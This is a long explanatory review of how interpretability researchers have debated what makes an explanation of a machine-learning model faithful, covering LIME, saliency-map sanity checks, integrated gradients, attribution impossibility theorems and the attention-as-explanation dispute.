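# How interpretability researchers have argued over what a faithful explanation must satisfy

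## What it means for an explanation to be faithful, plausible or sufficient

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what trained models do in terms people can understand. Researchers in the field call an explanation of a model's output faithful if it accurately represents what produced that output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The two are easy to confuse because readers can immediately judge whether an explanation is convincing but usually can't check whether it is true of the model. Since about 2016, researchers have disagreed over what faithfulness requires and which tests can establish it.

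### Why a trained network needs explaining

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the constants, called weights, by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Engineers can inspect every weight and still not know why the network gave a particular answer, because there may be billions of weights and no single one represents a rule such as "refuse applicants with high debts".

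Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people trust them after long use. Their examples were postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They argued that other systems need explanations because the problem is incompletely stated. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or write a full notion of fairness into a program that approves loans, so a good test score leaves part of the goal unmeasured.

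*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. Asthma patients in the hospital records did die less often, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first would have given these patients less of the treatment that had lowered their risk.

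A classifier can be accurate on a test while relying on irrelevant words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined one that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. Explanations of its individual decisions pointed to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. The researchers then removed many of the misleading words and trained a second version, which did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing between the two by test score would have picked the one that did worse on the new pages.

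In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that interpretability could itself become a way of evaluating models, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Those conditions are hard to meet because a false explanation of a model can be as readable as a true one.

### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture. A rationale is a subset of the input, such as a few words of a film review, presented as the basis of the output. Researchers can also explain a network by identifying a group of components inside it and describing what the group computes. Language models can write explanations in prose, including a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text before an answer.

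An explanation may be local, covering one decision (such as why a bank rejected a loan), or global, covering the model's behaviour in general. Either kind has to describe what the model uses, not just what it contains. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing models, gives the example of a translation model that encodes the grammatical structure of a sentence. Finding that structure in the model does not show that the model uses it to translate.

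Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model is trained. The alternative is to build a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a formula with few terms. Such a model is its own explanation, so the problem of faithfulness seems to disappear.

Lipton doubted that readable models form such a clear class. He distinguished three criteria, and a model can meet one without meeting the others: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, which he called simulatability; each part of the model has an intuitive meaning; or the training procedure has provable properties. Nobody can hold a linear formula with thousands of terms in mind, even though linear formulas are the standard example of a readable model, and Lipton argued that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.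 Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by his three criteria and describes interpretability as an ill-defined concept.

### One loan refusal, four properties

Suppose a bank uses a network to decide on loans. The network rejects an applicant, and the bank tells her the reason was her low income. She believes it, as most people would, because lenders do care about income. But when a member of staff reruns the network with her income doubled, and then with it multiplied by ten, the application is still rejected. When her postcode is changed, it is approved. The bank's explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that named the postcode would be faithful, though she might find it harder to believe.

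Sufficiency and necessity are narrower properties that can be tested by experiment. The parts of the input that an explanation names are sufficient if they produce the output on their own. In this case, her postcode is sufficient if an application containing it is refused whatever the other entries are. The named parts are necessary if the output would not occur without them.

Sufficiency and necessity do not always go together. Suppose the network refuses everyone in the applicant's district and everyone with three missed payments, and she has missed three. Her postcode is sufficient for the refusal but not necessary, because the missed payments would lead to a refusal anyway. An explanation that named only the postcode would pass a test of sufficiency while omitting the missed payments, which counted just as much. It would fail a test of necessity even though the postcode does bear on the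 decision. Now suppose instead that the network refuses only people who live in her district and ask for more than 20,000 dollars. Both facts are then necessary, and neither is sufficient alone. Much of the later argument about faithfulness concerns how far passing such tests shows that an explanation is faithful.

The difference between faithfulness and plausibility is even sharper, and Lyu and colleagues illustrate it with two extremes. A complete copy of a network's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation of the network but would mean nothing to any reader. Researchers could also ask people which features they themselves would consider, then present the answers as an explanation of the network. Readers would find that explanation entirely convincing, even though it would have nothing to do with the network.

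When an explanation looks wrong, readers also can't tell why from the explanation alone. For example, an explanation of a film-review classifier might give the most weight to "the" and "a" and ignore "awesome". The explanation may be false, or the classifier may really depend on those words because of some accident in its training data.

People can find an explanation convincing even when the model's prediction is wrong. In *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. A reader's approval therefore reveals little about the model, though these explanations may still have been faithful, since an explanation can accurately describe how a model made a mistake. Convincing but unfaithful explanations are most dangerous when someone has a motive to mislead. Lyu and colleagues cite work on credit,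 college admissions and predicting reoffending in which an unfaithful explanation could hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

In *Interpretability evaluation*, guidance from a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems, Ward asks separately whether an explanation of a safety-related system satisfies the people who need it and whether it is faithful to the model's workings. The distinction matters for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If part of the evidence is an explanation that convinces its readers but is false of the model, the argument can persuade a regulator that an unsafe system is safe.

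### Where the vocabulary came from

Most researchers now cite the definition of faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). The paper credits the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a book on mathematical logic, *Harvey Friedman's research on the foundations of mathematics* (1985). The credit appears to be a mistake, because the logicians' term has nothing to do with explaining a trained model. In logic, one formal theory interprets another if it proves a translation of every theorem of the other, and the interpretation is faithful if the first theory proves the translations of no other sentences. Visser (2018), in *The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle*, discusses a theorem of Friedman's about interpretations of this kind. The logicians' phrase is also older than the book, since it appears in the title of *Consistency and faithful interpretations*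 (1962). Lyu and colleagues repeated the 1985 citation in their survey.

The sense that matters here was in use by 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues held that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model. They asked for local fidelity instead, meaning that the explanation must match how the model behaves in the neighbourhood of the input in question. Their method, LIME, looks for such an explanation by experiment. To explain a classifier's decision on a text x, it produces thousands of variants of x with randomly chosen words missing, runs the classifier f on each, and fits a simple weighted sum of words, g, to the results. It looks for the g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

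Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the variants z, and the weight π(z) shrinks as a variant departs further from x, so g has to agree with f mainly close to the original text. This sum measures how unfaithful g is locally. The second term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity, and for text it becomes infinite if g uses more than a fixed number of words. Faithfulness and readability are therefore separate terms, and the word limit can make g less faithful in exchange for keeping it short. If the classifier behaves irregularly even near x, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well.

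"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by training interpretable classifiers that used at most ten features for any input. The important features were therefore known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to those classifiers, but nobody has a list of the important features to compare against for an opaque network, where explanations are needed more.

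In another experiment they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a feature it might be using rose from 12 to 25. Here too the experimenters knew which feature the classifier used, because they had chosen it.

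Lipton worried about explanations that aren't tied to how a model makes its decisions. He described a system in which one model learns to play a game and a second learns to produce comments like those of human players. Because the second model is trained to imitate people, its comments may not describe the first model's decisions at all, "however plausible they appear". He saw a similar problem in college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguises discrimination by race or gender.

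Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, applied this worry to interpretability research itself. Herman called an explanation strategy descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it matches less closely in order to suit the user. Persuasion in this sense need not be dishonest, and even shortening an explanation counts. But people tend to trust models that fit their expectations, so a study that scores explanations by user trust can reward one that agrees with a user's mistaken picture of the model. Researchers will then copy the methods that scored best.

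Herman's remedy was to build the most accurate explanation first and simplify it in a separate step, so that the researcher controls how much accuracy is lost. For instance, a researcher could fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut it to 10. The paper offers an argument but no experiment, and Jacovi and Goldberg list it as withdrawn in their references. Both they and Lyu and colleagues still cite it when they define plausibility.

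### Predicting the model from its explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed tests in which people do more than give their opinion of an explanation. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to work out what change to the input would change it. The bank's letter would do badly on this test, because anyone who believed it would wrongly predict that a higher income would lead to approval.

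Simulatability now often means success at this kind of prediction, whereas Lipton used the word for a person's ability to work through the model itself. Measuring this success puts a number on a vague idea, but the score can also reflect other things. An explanation that simply contained the model's answer would score perfectly. Lyu and colleagues note that the leak can be subtler, as when the word "not" in an explanation gives away the answer in a task that asks whether one sentence contradicts another. A faithful explanation may also score poorly because it is too hard to follow.

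Researchers have also used language models in place of the human observer, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations. The paper treats simulatability as a measure of an explanation's usefulness, distinct from internal faithfulness.

### One word for several things

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found papers that used the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They treat "fidelity" as a synonym of faithfulness, but other researchers use it more narrowly to mean the share of cases in which a simple stand-in model makes the same decision as the original. A stand-in could agree every time and still reach its decisions through a different process. Jacovi and Goldberg list "descriptive accuracy" as another name for roughly the same idea as faithfulness.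 Plausibility also has other names. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) calls it "persuasibility", which researchers often measure by comparing an explanation with the words or image regions that human annotators marked as important.

"Completeness" causes the most confusion because it has different meanings in work on feature attribution and work on circuits. Attribution completeness requires the scores given to input features to add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a reference input. Many different sets of scores can satisfy that rule, including wrong ones. Circuit completeness requires a circuit, a subset of a network's components said to carry out one task, to include every component that contributes to that task.

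Most researchers define faithfulness by whichever test they run, so agreeing on terms would not end the dispute. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks these tests down into which inputs they compare, how they assess the model's responses and how they combine the results into one number. Tests that differ on these points can rank the same explanations differently.

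## Saliency maps and the test of randomizing the model

A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a heat map over an image. By 2017 researchers had many ways to produce these maps but no agreed way to tell which were faithful. Some proposed rules that every attribution method should obey, while others looked for tests that a faithful method should pass.

### From a gradient to a picture

The simplest saliency map shows, for each pixel, how fast the classifier's score for a class would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and the rest of the image stayed the same. This rate is the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the score and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. The derivatives for all pixels form the gradient. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass from the score to the pixels. The software displays the derivatives as an image,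 often without their signs.

Plain gradient maps tend to look noisy, and researchers proposed many variants. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero during the backward pass at each ReLU, a common unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. GradCAM works from the network's last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation.

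Nobody has a correct saliency map to compare others with, as Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) point out in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. Researchers therefore often judged maps by appearance, which measures only plausibility. A map that traced the outline of a bird, for example, seemed better than a cloud of speckles.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered two more objective tests and rejected both. One test alters the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the class score falls, but the altered image may look like nothing in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. The other measures how much of the map lies inside a box that a person drew around the object, but a network may also use the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly, and a faithful map would score lower for showing it.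 They concluded that no experiment they could think of could separate a fault in the attribution method from odd model behaviour or side effects of altering the data.

### Axioms and integrated gradients

Some researchers turned to axioms based on comparing the input with a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black image.

The first axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero score. Plain gradients violate this axiom. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. Guided backpropagation violates the axiom for a similar reason.

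The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input, however they compute it. Two older methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), violate this axiom because they pass the score back through the layers using ratios of finite differences instead of derivatives. The chain rule, which lets derivatives combine across layers, does not hold for such ratios.

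Sundararajan and colleagues also asked for attribution completeness, which implies sensitivity: if only one feature differs from the reference, its score has to account for the entire change in output. Their own method, integrated gradients, satisfies all of these. For a network F, an input x and a reference x′, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference to the input. The method averages the derivative for feature i along that line and multiplies it by how much the feature changed. In the example above, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are usually enough to approximate the integral.

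Attribution methods can follow many routes from the reference to the input, including a straight line. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that methods based on such routes are the only ones that satisfy attribution completeness, implementation invariance and two further axioms. One requires a score of zero for any feature the function ignores. The other, linearity, requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks to equal the weighted sum of their attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable features alike.

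The result is weak because averaging over several paths also satisfies the axioms. The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, does this by switching features from reference to input one at a time and averaging over every order. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer seemed "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the straight-line path from other sets of axioms, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), every such derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) objects that the usual axioms push methods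 towards similar attributions. If so, agreement between two methods that satisfy them is poor evidence that either is right.

Implementation invariance requires the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal steps are quite different. Integrated gradients, which satisfies this axiom, can therefore be faithful to how outputs depend on inputs but not to the process inside the network.

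### What the scores mean for a product

Two reasonable attributions can differ by a factor of two even for a function as simple as f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂. The output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). The derivative for x₁ is x₂, and both features equal α on the straight line between the two points. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ the integral of α from 0 to 1, which is 0.5, and gives x₂ the same. Gradient times input uses only the derivative at the input and gives each feature 1, which is also how much the output falls when either feature is set to zero.

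The 0.5 is each feature's share of the credit for the output's rise of 1 between reference and input, which the method divides equally between two features with identical roles. The 1 is the predicted fall in output if that feature alone were set to zero, assuming that the function continues in a straight line. It does here, so the prediction is right for each feature separately. It is wrong for both together, because the two predictions add up to a fall of 2, and an output of 1 cannot fall that far.

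Both features are necessary and neither is sufficient, but a person could not tell this from the scores 0.5 and 0.5 alone. Integrated gradients gives the same two scores for the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, where deleting one feature removes only half of the output.

Even with a numerical test of faithfulness, whether integrated gradients or gradient times input scores better on this example depends on which features the tester deletes. One such test is infidelity, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* includes in its comparison. It adds up the scores of the deleted features, subtracts the fall in output and squares the difference. If the tester deletes one feature, integrated gradients has an error of (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 and gradient times input has none. If the tester deletes both, integrated gradients has no error and gradient times input has an error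 of (2 − 1)² = 1.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test of saliency methods that doesn't require knowing the correct map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, recomputed the map and compared it with the original. If a method gives nearly the same map for both networks, it cannot be describing anything the trained network learned.

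They ran the test on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST. In the main version, they randomized one block of layers after another, starting from the output, in 17 stages for Inception v3. In another version, they randomized a single layer at a time and left the others as trained. They measured the similarity of the saliency maps in several ways, including the rank correlation between pixel scores, with and without their signs, and SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity between images.

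In a second test, researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, which left it no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map looked the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it could not be showing any real relationship between images and labels. For example, a map that highlights the same parts of a medical scan after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses does not explain the diagnosis.

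Gradient and GradCAM maps changed under both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM maps did not change, no matter how much of the network was randomized. After label shuffling, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as having fully passed.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the maps still scored as similar to the originals on measures that ignored signs. But the signs were scrambled, and the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input. Even if the gradient is pure noise, the product is a noisy copy of the image, and people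 recognize the bird in it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Its images looked strikingly like some saliency maps and often highlighted what a person would expect the classifier to use. The researchers also showed how a network's structure can produce edges without any learning. In a network with one convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same across a uniform patch of the image and changes at an edge.

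### Shifting the input

In the randomization test, researchers change the network and expect the map to change. Kindermans and colleagues had earlier done the reverse, making a change that does not affect the network's decisions and expecting the map to stay the same. They added the same constant vector m to every image and changed the first layer's bias, the constant added to each weighted sum, from b to b − wᵀm. The two changes cancel exactly, because wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b. The adjusted network keeps the original weights and gives each shifted image the same answer that the original network gives the unshifted image.

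Kindermans and colleagues gave one digit classifier pixel values between 0 and 1 and its twin values between −1 and 0. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps were identical for the two. Gradient times input maps differed because that method multiplies by the shifted pixel values. Integrated gradients maps differed when the reference was a vector of zeros but not when it was the darkest image in the data, though a checkerboard-shaped shift made them differ with that reference too. The researchers also designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat, so that the explanation for a digit visibly contained the cat.

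Defenders of integrated gradients answer part of this criticism by pointing out that the two maps compare the digit with different references. In the shifted encoding, a vector of zeros represents an all-white image instead of an all-black one. The maps would have agreed if the experimenters had shifted the reference along with the images. On this view the formula is not at fault, but its users need to know what their reference represents, and they could not tell from the map if they had chosen a bad one.

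| Method | Random weights | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | passes | passes |
| Guided backpropagation | fails | passes |
| Gradient times input | signs change, image stays visible | fails |
| Integrated gradients | signs change, image stays visible | depends on the reference |

Guided backpropagation does well on one test and badly on the other, so neither test can serve as a general measure of faithfulness.

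### Replies to the randomization test

Sundararajan and Taly, inventors of integrated gradients, were the first to object. Their paper *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) replied to a workshop version of the test, which had reported correlations near 1 for their method on MNIST. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black reference their score is exactly zero for any network. These shared zeros inflate the correlation. When Sundararajan and Taly left out those pixels, it dropped to about 0.4, roughly the correlation they found after multiplying one image by two unrelated random vectors. When they kept the signs of the scores, it dropped to zero. They did not claim to have shown that the maps were trustworthy, and they agreed that people look at pictures rather than numbers. The larger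 2018 paper reported signed and unsigned results side by side.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task explained why methods had failed the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even an untrained network's map may highlight the digit, which is also the right answer for the trained network. They built tasks in which the right maps for the two networks should differ. In one, they paired images from two groups of ImageNet classes, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the untrained one, so its maps can depend on the model. However, the evidence consists of example maps that the reader judges by eye, and the original failure still stands on ordinary photographs,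 where most people would use the method. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that if nearly every method can pass a well-designed version of the test, it may be too weak to choose between them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how the experimenter randomizes the weights.

The most detailed criticism came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They began by showing that two tests gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and LRP, which several of them had helped to develop, scored poorly under randomization. But when the researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the fall in the network's score, both methods clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients.

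They traced the conflict partly to the similarity measure. SSIM contains a term for the covariance between two maps, and they proved that maps with zero covariance are rated least similar. A method that produced fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score on the randomization test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which improves their score for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

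The other part of their explanation is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to dominate the random weights above them. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, the outputs before and after randomizing a single layer remained strongly correlated. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, and the test would penalize it for that.

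Binder and colleagues still accepted that a saliency map should change with the model's weights. They concluded that the randomization test should only be pass or fail, because among methods that pass, a bigger change in the map does not mean a better explanation.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The other drops the comparison between maps and measures how much more disordered a map becomes when the entire network is random:

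(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of the map's scores, which is high when they are spread evenly over many values. This version ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, reversing the 2018 order. But in some settings it ranked LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad below a purely random map. The maps from all ten real methods changed at least somewhat, so all ten passed the pass-or-fail test, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests for consistency. The repaired versions generally did better than the original, but most ratings were between 0.55 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

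Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized a new image model from the top layer down, found that its saliency maps changed a great deal, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test cannot support that conclusion, because random maps would have changed just as much.

### The impossibility theorems

The axioms also turned out to have a drawback. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions can answer the questions people usually bring to them, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both questions concern how the output changes when one feature changes slightly from its current value.

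Suppose a network scores an applicant using only her income, giving her 0.7 at her actual income and 0.2 at the reference income. Attribution completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.5, the difference between the two scores, whatever the function does between those points. The attribution is therefore the same whether the function is rising at her income or has peaked just below it and is falling, in which case earning slightly more would lower her score.

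The general theorem covers every method that satisfies attribution completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. (Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.) It shows that for any behaviour in the small neighbourhood the user is asking about, and any attribution value, some model has both. The theorem assumes that the reference, which may be a collection of inputs, lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, as ReLU networks can.

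Suppose a user must decide from the attribution alone whether a model's output is rising or falling. Call the lowest probability of a correct answer, over all the rising models, the specificity, and the lowest over all the falling models the sensitivity. The theorem then says

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

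This is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce models like this, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They changed features by up to 10% of their range to find the true answers, then compared these with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

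Integrated gradients divides the difference between a model's output on an input and its output on a reference input among the input's features. The theorems do not show an error in this calculation, but its result does not measure how the output responds to small changes near the input. People do mistakenly read it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

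The usual methods are still all reliable if the model is linear. For small enough changes to the input, the plain gradient gives the right answer, even though it violates the sensitivity axiom. For larger changes, a user can run the model many times on altered inputs. Suppose a user wants to check whether ten watermark pixels affect a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. About 20,000 runs would detect a real effect over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for a narrow question stated in advance.

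### Attribution tests in 2026

Recent work has mostly identified limits rather than settled on a test. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a limit that arises when features are strongly correlated, such as income and savings. Equally accurate models may then rely on different features, so a ranking of features cannot stay the same each time a bank retrains its model and also be faithful to every version. The framework in *Navigating Disagreement* for choosing between tests covers only those that vary the input and keep the model fixed, so it does not apply to randomizing the model.

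Researchers have also begun applying attribution methods to concepts inside a network instead of pixels, and they can check these scores by intervening on the concepts. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's internal activations from a few active units, which researchers then read as concepts. It compared the scores of 116 units with the effects of changing each one directly. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the correlation with the size of the effect was between 0.26 and 0.28. The correlation with its direction was indistinguishable from zero, so the scores weakly indicated which units mattered, but not whether strengthening one would raise or lower the output.

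## The quarrel over attention weights and the definitions that followed

Saliency methods add a calculation to a trained network, but many networks that process language already contained numbers that looked like a feature attribution. Researchers often presented these numbers, called attention weights, as explanations. Three papers tested that practice in 2019. The dispute among them was partly over what "explanation" means, and Jacovi and Goldberg responded by writing down the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness.

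### How attention weights came to serve as explanations

The networks in this dispute had three parts. An encoder turns the words of a text into vectors (lists of numbers) h₁, h₂ and so on, one for each position. An attention module scores each vector and converts the scores into weights α₁, α₂ and so on, which are never negative and add up to 1. A classifier then computes the output from the weighted sum

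h = Σ αₜ hₜ

Training adjusts all three parts together. If a network classifies a film review as negative and the weight at the word "waste" is 0.6, a reader would naturally conclude that "waste" accounts for most of the classification. The weights require no reference input or extra method, and they are part of the calculation that produces the output. Researchers displayed them as heat maps over the text, with the highest-weighted words in the darkest colour.

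But the weights apply to vectors, not words. Most of the encoders were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and carry information from one word to the next. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020) gives the example of a vector at the word "movie" that draws 80% of its content from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". A high weight on that vector doesn't show that "movie" itself mattered.

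### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights should produce a different output. One of the two had promoted attention as a source of interpretability in earlier work.

Jain and Wallace trained networks to judge film reviews, sort news articles, look for adverse drug reactions in tweets, detect diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, answer questions about a passage, and decide whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the networks used a BiLSTM encoder. For comparison, they also trained networks with a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so each word's vector contains no information from the neighbouring words.

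"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients and with the change in output after deleting each word in turn. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put the words in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For BiLSTMs, average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the task, and was 0.37 on long film reviews. With a simpler encoder, it was about 0.65 on the same reviews.

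Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is arbitrary, and these could push τ towards zero even if the two rankings agreed on the important words. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem but doubted that it explained their results. Gradients and word deletion usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, although every comparison included the same irrelevant words.

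They tested the second property by changing the weights of a trained network while leaving its vectors and classifier alone. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They then searched for weights α̃ as different as possible from the original weights α:

maximize JSD(α̃, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two sets of weights and cannot exceed about 0.69. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. The limit ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

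For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the original ones by nearly the maximum possible amount. In one film review, the original weights emphasized "waste", and the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. With alternative weights that emphasized "was", the probability was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction.

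In a task with two classes, the classifier takes the dot product of h and a fixed vector θ and converts it into a probability. Because h is a weighted sum, the dot product equals Σ αₜ sₜ, where sₜ = θ · hₜ is the score that position t would receive on its own. If the encoder has spread the review's negative sentiment across all positions, every sₜ may be about −4.6. Any attention weights that add up to 1 then give a total of about −4.6, and so the same probability of about 0.01.

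The diabetes task was a partial exception. A few words in a discharge summary are almost certain signs of the disease, and when the network detected diabetes, altering the attention weights usually changed the output.

### A lower bar for attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test for attention, asking only whether a weight reflects the importance of the vector it applies to, whatever words that vector represents. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and ran the classifier again.

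In the networks that placed attention on whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the predicted probabilities more than removing a random one. But on each of four datasets, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of the test documents. Documents often contain several sentences that point to the same answer, so this result alone is only weak evidence against attention weights as explanations.

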